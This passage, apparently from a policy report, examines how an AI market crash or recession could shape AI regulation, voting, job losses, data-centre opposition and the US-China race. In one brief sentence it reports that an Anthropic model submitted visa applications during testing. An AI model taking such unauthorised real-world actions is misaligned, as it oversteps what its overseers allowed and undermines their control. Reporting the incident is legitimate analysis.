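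A deeper crash could make members of Congress more cautious about proposing limits on AI. On 4 November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. When shares plunged, some people blamed her, although analysts warned against explaining a market-wide fall by one social media post. Rossmann (2026) claims in *Arizona Rep. Ansari Accused Of Tanking Shaky Stock Market With Tweet* that Democratic operatives feared voters would hold the party responsible for losses in their pension funds. Rossmann names none of the operatives, but the worry is reasonable. Proposing a pause during a boom risks slowing growth a little, whereas a legislator who proposes one during a crash may be blamed for the crash itself.

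### The auditors

On 3 December, with the Nasdaq well below its October record, the White House announced safety deadlines that six companies had accepted: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each will also announce a timetable for technical controls, with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January. By then each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its progress, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

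The companies were adding deadlines to an accord they had signed on 29 September, a week before the Nasdaq's record and therefore before the sell-off. Gold and Talcott (2026) raised doubts about its enforcement at the time in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. The government's AI task force also took its first action because of a safety incident. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The sell-off might have made the companies more eager to reassure investors, but there is no public evidence that it affected the deadlines.

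The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). AI companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, which the history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests is a weakness. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client. The arrangement can work, since companies choose their financial auditors too, but after Enron Congress decided that the auditors themselves had to be inspected.

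The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have recently had to report informally to the White House, which raises concerns about their independence.

### Local votes, state laws and Europe

The quickest restrictions may come from towns and counties. On election day, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Gage. The bank UBS estimates that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times.

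Even a loss that large would cause only a short delay. If a developer's 100 units of compute would normally grow to 330 in a year, losing 30% of the additions would leave it with 261, a little over two months behind. It would lose less if it could build elsewhere, and Newton warns that developers can move data centres to other states or countries. These votes could still worsen a crash by frightening the investors who pay for construction everywhere.

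States have also passed laws about catastrophic risk, but they did so during the boom, so the sell-off did not influence them. California's has been in force since January 2026. The governors of New York and Illinois signed theirs in December 2025 and July 2026, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The election may have saved these laws, because the Democratic victory disrupted Republican plans to override state rules on AI, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Democrats win Congress*.

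The penalties are small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. A crash might also expose gaps in what the laws cover. If cheap second-hand chips let a small group discover a powerful new method, the group's revenue would probably be far below New York's threshold. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic already trains most of its models with fewer. Developers short of money would have even more reason to look for cheaper training methods, so more of their models could fall outside California's law.

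Slow growth helped to weaken AI regulation in the European Union even without a crash. In November 2025, when AI shares were booming, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses after years of weak growth. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will now start in August 2028. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing the risk of losing control of them, have applied since August 2025.

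## Do job losses and unrest make the public and politicians more cautious about AI?

Slow growth helped to weaken Europe's AI rules, while American towns turned away data centres during a boom. A slump could therefore make politics either more or less cautious about AI. Hardship may change what people worry about and whom they vote for, and it may also leave governments too weak to respond much. Most of the research on these effects concerns climate change and banking crises, so some of it may not apply to AI.

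### What people worry about

In a 2010 paper subtitled *The Chilling Effect of Recession*, the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen studied concern about climate change during the Great Recession. When unemployment rose in a US state, people there searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". They also became less likely to say in national surveys that global warming was happening or that they supported policies to limit it. In California counties where unemployment had risen, fewer people named the environment as the most important policy issue.

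Other researchers have not always found this pattern. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found no sign that people stopped believing in climate change because their own finances or local economy had got worse. They thought voters were more likely to be copying politicians, since many Republicans turned against climate policy in those years. In Britain, worry about climate change barely fell in the first months of the pandemic, although the economy shrank by about a fifth. Hardship seems more likely to distract people from a distant danger than to persuade them that it isn't real.

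A catastrophe caused by AI also seems distant to most people, so a slump would probably push it down their list of concerns. But few people blamed climate change for the Great Recession, whereas many might blame AI for the loss of their jobs. The public could then become more worried about AI in general and less interested in whether it might escape human control.

Americans grew wary of AI without an economic slump. The Pew Research Center found that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Unemployment stayed below 4% during the rise, so the arrival of ChatGPT is a better explanation than hardship. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. Since most voters already favour caution, a slump would mainly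 change how strongly they favour it and which dangers they worry about.

### Whom they vote for

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) used 827 elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870 to study how voting changed after banking crises. In the five years after a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would have reached 13%. The far left did not gain as much. Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on voting, and even very deep slumps had a much weaker effect if the banks survived. Most of the changes had faded a decade after the crisis.

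*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), by the same economists, suggests reasons for the difference. Voters may see a war or an oil shock as bad luck but a banking crisis as the result of bad policy and favouritism. Banking crises may also cause uglier disputes between creditors and debtors, and they usually lead to bailouts, which voters hate.

The study covers only banking crises, so it gives no reason to expect an AI market crash to radicalise voters unless the losses reached the banks. Mass layoffs caused by AI might radicalise voters even without a banking crisis, because companies choose to replace staff with software and voters would not easily put the layoffs down to bad luck. They would be angrier still if the government then rescued AI companies.

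It is harder to say what those voters would do about AI, because people can lose their jobs to a technology and vote against something else. Funke and colleagues note that far-right politicians often blame minorities or foreigners, and earlier waves of automation seem to have helped such politicians. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that American areas with more industrial robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar shift towards the radical right in Western Europe. But neither group was choosing politicians who promised to limit robots. The political scientist Nicole Wu found that Americans whose jobs were easiest to automate were more likely to oppose free trade and immigration.

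AI companies may find it harder than robot makers did to avoid blame for job losses, because they have publicly predicted them. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% of Americans said they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.

Some populists on the American right are also hostile to AI companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced two bills in 2025. One, introduced with a Democrat, would make companies report the jobs they cut because of AI. The other would make developers submit advanced models for government testing, and it covers the danger that an AI might escape human control. A vote for a politician like Hawley could help safety work even if the voter cared only about jobs.

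### Can governments still act?

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) argue in *Resolving Debt Overhang* that financial crises divide voters and weaken governments just when reform would be most useful. They compared the five years before each crisis with the five years after, across 70 countries. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56%, and the opposition gained 8 points. The figures include governments that came to power after the crisis, so voters punishing whoever was in charge doesn't fully explain the change.

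Both sides also became more divided internally. Two legislators picked at random from a governing coalition have, on average, a 20% chance of belonging to different parties, and that chance rose by 2.5 percentage points after a crisis.

The evidence that weak governments then fail to pass reforms is less clear, as Mian and colleagues acknowledge. They scored financial regulation in seven areas, each from 0 to 1, and found that most changes after crises were much smaller than 0.1. For comparison, adopting the first international standards for bank capital would move a country's bank supervision score by about 0.33. But small average changes can hide large reforms in opposite directions. When they counted large reforms in either direction, the results were too imprecise to show whether crises made such reforms more or less likely.

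Governments did tend to tighten some rules after banking crises. They imposed more controls on credit, made it harder for new banks to enter the market and nationalized more banks. This fits the history of American financial laws, in which crises led to stricter rules on the industry that caused them.

The effect of deadlock on AI depends on what can happen without a new law. American developers don't need a licence to train a model, so they can continue if Congress is deadlocked. But a data centre needs planning permission and a connection to the grid, and a divided council can delay both by failing to decide. Deadlock would also make it harder for Congress to override state AI laws or vote for a rescue. It would restrain a president less, since presidents can change policy by executive order without Congress.

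### Budget cuts and unrest

Recessions cause much less unrest than cuts in public spending do. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents in years when the government increased spending, 2.7 when it cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it cut by 5% or more. Tax rises had only a small effect.

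Their estimates separate the effect of cuts from that of weak growth. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, increasing spending cuts from 1% to 10% of GDP raises the expected number of incidents in a year from 0.1 to 1. If cuts stay at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to 0.27.

A downturn can cause both budget cuts and unrest, so it is hard to tell whether the cuts themselves cause unrest. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, Ponticelli and Voth looked at cuts they could predict from neighbouring countries' earlier budgets, and still found more unrest after larger cuts. The link appeared only in democracies and was stronger where more people had telephones, presumably because they could organise more easily.

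If this applies to AI, unrest would depend less on how many jobs disappeared than on how governments treated the people who lost them. In the United States, a cut of 3% of GDP would be more than $900 billion a year, and the federal government could borrow instead of cutting spending. Most states have to balance their budgets, so they would be more likely to cut services. Taxing AI companies' profits could avoid some of those cuts at little risk of unrest, but an AI market crash would make this harder by shrinking the profits.

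Most protesters after such cuts would be demanding the return of their benefits or services, and a government could satisfy them without restricting AI.

### How many jobs has AI taken?

Unemployment caused by AI is still hard to find in the American figures. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, but the total for January to November was 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, more than 16 times the October figure, bringing the AI total for the year to 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

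American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The cuts they attributed to AI this year average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that total. Some of those cuts are planned for later years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that insurers and makers of consumer goods, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI.

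Young workers show the clearest signs of harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. Their latest figures, reported in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), show that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 19% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. Young people's employment also held up in jobs where AI helps workers instead of replacing them.

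Interest rates may explain part of this. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet showing that many of the exposed jobs are in industries that suffer when interest rates rise, such as finance and information. Employers began advertising fewer of these jobs before ChatGPT was released, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply.

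Broader surveys have found little effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment was not unusually high in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

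*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may instead be slowing hiring. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring or firing, with the layoffs coming later. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year, though retirement and lower immigration can also cause such a fall.

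Slow hiring would probably produce less political anger than layoffs. When a factory closes, hundreds of people who know one another lose their jobs on the same day, and they know whom to blame. A graduate who can't find a job can't be sure that AI is the reason. Graduates who give up looking aren't counted as unemployed in the official rate.

### Who gets the blame for the next recession?

The labour economist Guy Berger expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in overall unemployment (Berger 2026, *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). He thinks AI will cause painful disruption in particular occupations but not lasting mass unemployment. If he is right, the next surge in unemployment will probably come from an ordinary downturn, though the public may still blame AI for it.

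Employers have a reason to blame layoffs on AI, because replacing staff with AI sounds more impressive to investors than falling sales. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on their official layoff notices whether automation was a reason, and almost none said yes in the first year. Either AI was causing few layoffs or companies preferred not to report it on a government form.

People currently have many things besides AI to blame for economic hardship. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the past year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker has become poorer. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI investment has also created jobs in manufacturing, which gained 13,000 in November. An AI market crash would put those jobs at risk, and workers who lost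 them might want more investment in AI.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. By November 2026, voters were voting against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure. People object to the noise, the water use and the loss of farmland, but electricity bills have probably made this a national issue.

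The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, nationally, prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster, because more customers were sharing the fixed costs of the grid. New demand can lower bills until the grid runs out of spare capacity, after which it can raise them.

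Voters have reacted to their electricity bills regardless. In November 2025, Georgia elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates its electricity prices, the party's first wins for this kind of statewide office in almost 20 years.

A recession could weaken this opposition. A large data centre may employ more than a thousand builders for a couple of years and then pay property taxes for decades, so a town with high unemployment and a shrinking budget might accept the noise. Kahn and Kotchen's results suggest such a trade-off. But a recession also makes electricity bills harder to pay, which could strengthen the opposition.

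An AI market crash could turn people against data centres even as construction slowed. Utilities are building power stations and lines for data centres that may never open. If a developer went bankrupt before paying for this infrastructure, regulators might let the utility charge its other customers for it. Households would then be paying for the AI boom after it had ended, and they could easily see who was responsible.

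### Protest and violence

Protests against AI companies have so far been small, and none of the best-known incidents followed a wave of layoffs. In September 2025, a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand a halt to developing more powerful AI. That November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it linked to a former anti-AI activist. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

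The worst violence against machines has happened when people were hungry. In 1811 and 1812, when trade was collapsing and bread was expensive, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed the machines that they thought were ruining them. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop it, and the machines stayed in use.

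Farm workers did better than the Luddites in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but many farmers gave up their machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The government couldn't guard every barn, and an individual farmer had little to gain from risking an attack. A data centre has guards and fences, and its owner has billions of dollars at stake, so attacks on data centres would probably fail, as the Luddites' attacks did.

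Violence could also reduce public support for safety advocates. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s and found that peaceful civil rights demonstrations won votes for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, who were promising law and order. If somebody who feared an AI catastrophe killed an executive or an engineer, politicians might treat peaceful campaigners as a security threat.

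### What would angry voters get?

Legislators facing voters who had lost their jobs would have several ways to respond, and most of them would do little for safety.

| Measure | Effect on the window | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans on data centres | Slightly longer, unless developers build elsewhere | None directly |
| A tax on the use of AI | Slightly longer | More money, if legislators set some aside for it |
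| Reports on jobs lost to AI | None | Almost none |
| Payments to people who lose their jobs | None | None, and there may be less pressure to limit AI |
| Government tests before powerful models are released | Longer if models fail | More testing and better security |

By funding safety work, a tax could do more good than its effect on the window suggests. A 10% tax on OpenAI's revenue would raise about $5 billion a year if sales held up. A tenth of that would provide $500 million for safety, more than a quarter of what the 13 largest philanthropic funders expect to give this year. This would depend on someone in the negotiations caring about safety, since angry voters would probably want all the money for themselves.

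Sharing the profits of AI with the public could work against safety. If households received dividends from government-held AI shares, people who had lost their jobs might come to depend on that money and oppose any rule that made AI companies less profitable.

Governments may also respond to hardship by promising growth from faster AI. Britain did this in January 2025, after years of stagnant productivity, when it announced a plan to increase publicly owned compute twentyfold by 2030 and create "AI growth zones" where developers could get planning permission and electricity more quickly. The next month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it repeatedly delayed its promised law on the most powerful models. A deep recession would make such promises more tempting, particularly if AI was one of the few industries still growing.

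Whether job losses and unrest make people more cautious about AI probably depends on whom they blame. If unemployment rises while AI companies report record profits, politicians can gain votes by restricting those companies, and proposals for testing powerful models could pass as part of a larger law about jobs. If a recession began with an oil shock or a banking crisis, AI could look like the way to end it. The effect of an AI market crash is harder to predict, because people would be angry with AI companies but would no longer see them as powerful enough to be dangerous.

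Election schedules also limit how quickly anger can change national policy. If unemployment surged in the United States in 2027, voters could not replace the president or Congress until November 2028, and the winners would take office the following January. Politicians might act earlier to save their seats, but voters would pressure town councils and utility regulators first. These bodies can delay construction for a while, but they have no power over how companies test their models.

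## Does economic trouble at home push countries to race or to negotiate?

A US president can change policy towards a rival country without waiting for an election or a new law. The White House largely controls export restrictions, summit meetings and much military research, so an economic slump could affect them within months. A president who feared for the economy might push American AI developers to work faster to outdo China. But an agreement with China could save money and calm investors, and governments in trouble have sometimes preferred agreements with rivals.

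### Why a slump might speed up a race

National-security framing means treating AI mainly as a source of national power, so that speed or secrecy outranks other aims. It took hold in the United States during a boom. In 2024, when unemployment was about 4%, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that in an AI race the other side might win, fear of falling behind might start a war, or hurried developers might lose control of AI.

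In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how this framing becomes an argument against safety rules. Its supporters assume that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any rule could. This holds only if a lead over rivals lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if racing without rules leaves the country safer. Abiri rejects all of these assumptions, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The shrinking gap is a good reason not to give up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage. It is a less convincing reason if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, because a country a few months ahead at that point might pull far ahead before its rival could catch up.

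A slump could strengthen the framing of AI as a race because leaders want growth, and AI is one of the few industries that promise it. A foreign threat also helps politicians get funding when budgets are tight. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of persuading people through fear, including, recently, fear of China. A legislator who could not win votes for a research programme on its merits might win them by calling it a defence against China.

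A slump could also reduce the time that a careful front-runner had meant to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and later "cash in" part of its lead to do extra work on alignment. If a slump cuts a country's lead from seven months to two, it can spend at most two months testing a dangerous model without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern for alignment. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who feared defeat might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

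However, a government that sees AI as a weapon may also want to restrict public access to it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. Such an order delays a model's release much more than it delays development of the next model, because the developer can still use the withheld model in its own research. It therefore does little to lengthen the window for safety work, and it may keep outside safety researchers from testing the model. The lost revenue would also hurt the developer more in a slump, when it might urgently need the money.

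### Sputnik and the Fifth Generation

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, about two months into an American recession. Within a year the United States had created ARPA and NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science and languages. This looks like a clear case of a recession and competition with a rival together speeding up technology.

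The recession probably contributed little. President Eisenhower did not think Sputnik was much of a threat, and he resisted the larger spending increases his critics wanted. The recession gave him another reason to resist because it cut tax receipts. Sputnik mattered more. Disputes over segregation and religious schools had helped block federal education aid in Congress for years. Two Alabama Democrats, Lister Hill and Carl Elliott, were already working on a plan to help students, and after Sputnik they could present it as a defence measure. This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates attach a ready proposal to a new problem.

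The two causes are easier to separate in the decision to go to the Moon. Another recession had ended in February 1961, but unemployment was still about 7%. In March, President Kennedy put off a decision on more money for the Apollo spacecraft. On 12 April Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and a few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. Unemployment had hardly changed since March, so the Soviet success and the embarrassment in Cuba explain his change of mind better than the economy does.

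The Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 also followed both a recession and a foreign challenge. American unemployment had reached 10.8% in late 1982, the year Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. But American military spending had started rising before the recession, so DARPA would probably have had money for computing anyway. The recession may have helped the initiative by making people take Japan more seriously, because Americans were already losing car and steel jobs to Japanese competition. Although Japan was an ally and its project was civilian, DARPA responded with military plans for a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

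Other cases suggest that an economic slump may add to research budgets, but that countries start to race only when they have a rival. The United States started funding Sematech, a chip research consortium meant to compete with Japan, during a long economic expansion. In 2022, with unemployment below 4%, it approved about $52 billion for the chip industry and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The recession of 2008–09 led to about $20 billion of extra research funding without a new foreign challenge, but legislators wanted that money mainly to support the economy, and it went largely to medical and basic science.

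### What ended the space race and the arms race?

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by 1975. The agency cancelled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970, when the economy was in recession for part of the year. But its budget had already been falling for several years while the economy grew. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money, and the United States was winning the race. Once American astronauts had landed in 1969, there was little reason to keep paying for speed. Cooperation with the Soviet Union then became easier, and crews from the two countries docked in orbit in 1975.

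The Apollo cuts are therefore weak evidence that economic slumps end races. They suggest that governments relax when they have a large and secure lead. An AI race has no agreed endpoint like the Moon landing, so the leader might never feel secure enough to stop.

The arms agreements of the late 1980s are better evidence that economic weakness can push a country to negotiate. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, and the military took perhaps 15% of national output, more than twice the American share. Then oil prices collapsed in 1986. Before meeting President Reagan in Reykjavik that October, Mikhail Gorbachev told colleagues that the country would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors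 confirm that they had done so.

Economic trouble had not led earlier Soviet leaders to do the same. The economy was already stagnating in November 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on these missiles. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think the growing cost of competition explains most of the later change, while others, such as Robert English, give more credit to new ideas among Gorbachev and his advisers. The costs were probably necessary for the change but not sufficient. A leader who saw the West as a mortal threat could have cut living standards further to pay for weapons, as North Korea did in the 1990s.

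While these negotiations went on, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme that broke a treaty it had signed in 1972. A government short of money may limit expensive weapons that inspectors can count and keep working on cheaper ones that they can't. This is a serious problem for AI agreements because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, outsiders can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles. Large data centres are easy to see, so a limit on compute would be easier to check than a ban on developing better algorithms. But after a crash, developers short of chips would rely more on better algorithms.

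### When a rival collapses

When the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists who had designed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons went months without pay, and Western governments feared that they would take their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In December 1991 Congress made $400 million available to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community later set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

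Such grants seem to have reduced the danger. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists in the early 2000s and found that roughly a fifth would consider working in such countries. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing to go. The survey covered only what scientists said they might do, and few are known to have gone, so it can't show how much weapons knowledge the programme kept from spreading.

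A bankrupt AI developer could create a similar problem. Its researchers would know methods that rivals wanted, and a thief could copy its best model onto a few hard drives. The company might lay off the people who protected that model, while creditors pressed it to sell whatever it could. A government could pay a few hundred security staff through the bankruptcy without rescuing the company's shareholders, and this would cost very little compared with the value of the model.

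### Do leaders in trouble pick fights?

Political scientists have long studied the idea that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract people from trouble at home. Jack Levy's 1988 review, *Domestic Politics and War*, found that most statistical studies of large numbers of countries showed no link between unrest at home and conflict abroad, or only a weak one, while historians of particular wars often found a strong link. Before Russia fought Japan in 1904, for example, a Russian minister wanted a short, victorious war to hold back revolution. Most of the statistical studies used data from 1955 to 1960, a fairly peaceful period, and many did not check whether domestic trouble had caused the conflict or resulted from it.

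Later research has not settled the matter. *Does the diversionary use of force threaten the democratic peace?* (Oneal and Tir 2006) covers the years from 1921 to 2001 and finds that slow growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start deadly disputes, although growth was rarely slow enough to have much effect. *Democracy and Diversion* (Williams and Brule 2009) argues that democracies themselves differ, depending on factors such as whether a coalition governs and how united its parties are. *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) examines two cases that should fit the theory well, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, and finds surprisingly little support for it in either.

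Rivals may also respond to a country's troubles. Levy notes that they might attack while it is weak, in which case the troubled country did not choose the conflict. They may instead become more careful. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* reports qualified support for the idea that likely targets try to avoid conflict with the United States when its leaders are in trouble at home. If so, studies that count only actual conflicts would understate how tempted those leaders were to use force.

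These studies mostly concern military force, which is an extremely dangerous way for leaders of nuclear powers to win votes. Promising to beat China at AI is much safer, so leaders might do it even if they would never start a war. The most relevant evidence is about what presidents say. *Diversionary cheap talk* (Carter, 2020) found that American presidents from 1945 to 2010 criticised foreign rivals more when the "misery index", unemployment plus inflation, was high. Democratic presidents did this most often. The index is now about 7.7, compared with about 21 in 1980, so on this measure a president still has little need for a distraction. Criticising China doesn't in itself build data centres, but it could make it embarrassing for a president to sign an agreement with China later.

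In China, leaders facing trouble at home have usually tried to calm relations abroad. *The myth of Chinese diversionary war* (Fravel, 2023) describes how the government settled border disputes with six neighbours between 1960 and 1963, during and after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The government also repaired relations with several Asian countries after crushing the protests of 1989. When the Shanghai share index fell by almost 45% in 2015 and early 2016, the government concentrated on steadying the markets. In earlier research, Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often through substantial compromises, and was more willing to compromise when its leaders felt insecure at home.

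An important exception is that Chinese leaders have used force in bad times to show that the country was not too weak to defend itself. Fravel explains both China's 1962 attack on India and its strong reaction when Japan bought disputed islands in 2012 this way. If the United States tightened chip controls during a Chinese slump, Beijing might similarly suspect it of exploiting the slump. A survey experiment in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* found no sign that an economic slowdown changed the foreign policy that Chinese people wanted, so public opinion may not push their leaders into conflict. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* describes a greater risk from Xi Jinping's rivals within the ruling elite, whose views such a survey would not capture.

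### How large is the American lead?

The best Chinese models seem to be several months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and called it the most capable Chinese model up to then.

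Other measures suggest a smaller gap between US and Chinese models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. On the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

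These findings conflict less than they seem to. A gap of a few percentage points can still take months to close, and companies choose which of their own test results to publish. DeepSeek's model did worse in the US government's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Since American developers keep stronger models unreleased for internal use, the gap between what each side can use for research may be larger than any public test shows.

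It is unclear whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Rendall and colleagues also see little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could persuade it to start. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States now allows it to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's wish to build up its own chip industry, so the low orders may not reflect a lack of urgency.

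Giving models away could help China in a worldwide slump. Companies that need to cut costs have more reason to use a cheap model they can run themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open approach to AI strengthens its dominance of industry. A slump might therefore lead more businesses worldwide to use Chinese models, even if it brought China no closer to the frontier.

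### A slump in one country or in both

The size of the lead limits how much an American slump can lengthen the window, because transformative AI arrives when the first country reaches it. Suppose that China is seven months behind and that two years without growth in compute would delay a country's developers by nine months to two years, as estimated earlier. If neither country's progress depends on the other's, the results are:

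| Where the slump happens | Delay to the first transformative AI | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 7 months | China, by 2 to 17 months |
| China alone | None | United States, by 16 to 31 months |
| Both | 9 to 24 months | United States, by 7 months |

In the first case, Chinese developers would overtake American ones, and the window would lengthen by only seven months, however long the American slump lasted. Under the break-even rule, that delay would offset a cut of about 19% in safety effort over three years. Most of the safety funding described earlier comes from the United States, so a slump there would cut safety work while doing little to delay AI.

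Seven months is probably too low, though. Chinese developers can learn from American models and published research, which is easier than making the discoveries themselves. If American progress at the frontier stopped, they would have to make more of those discoveries, with fewer advanced chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making those chips.

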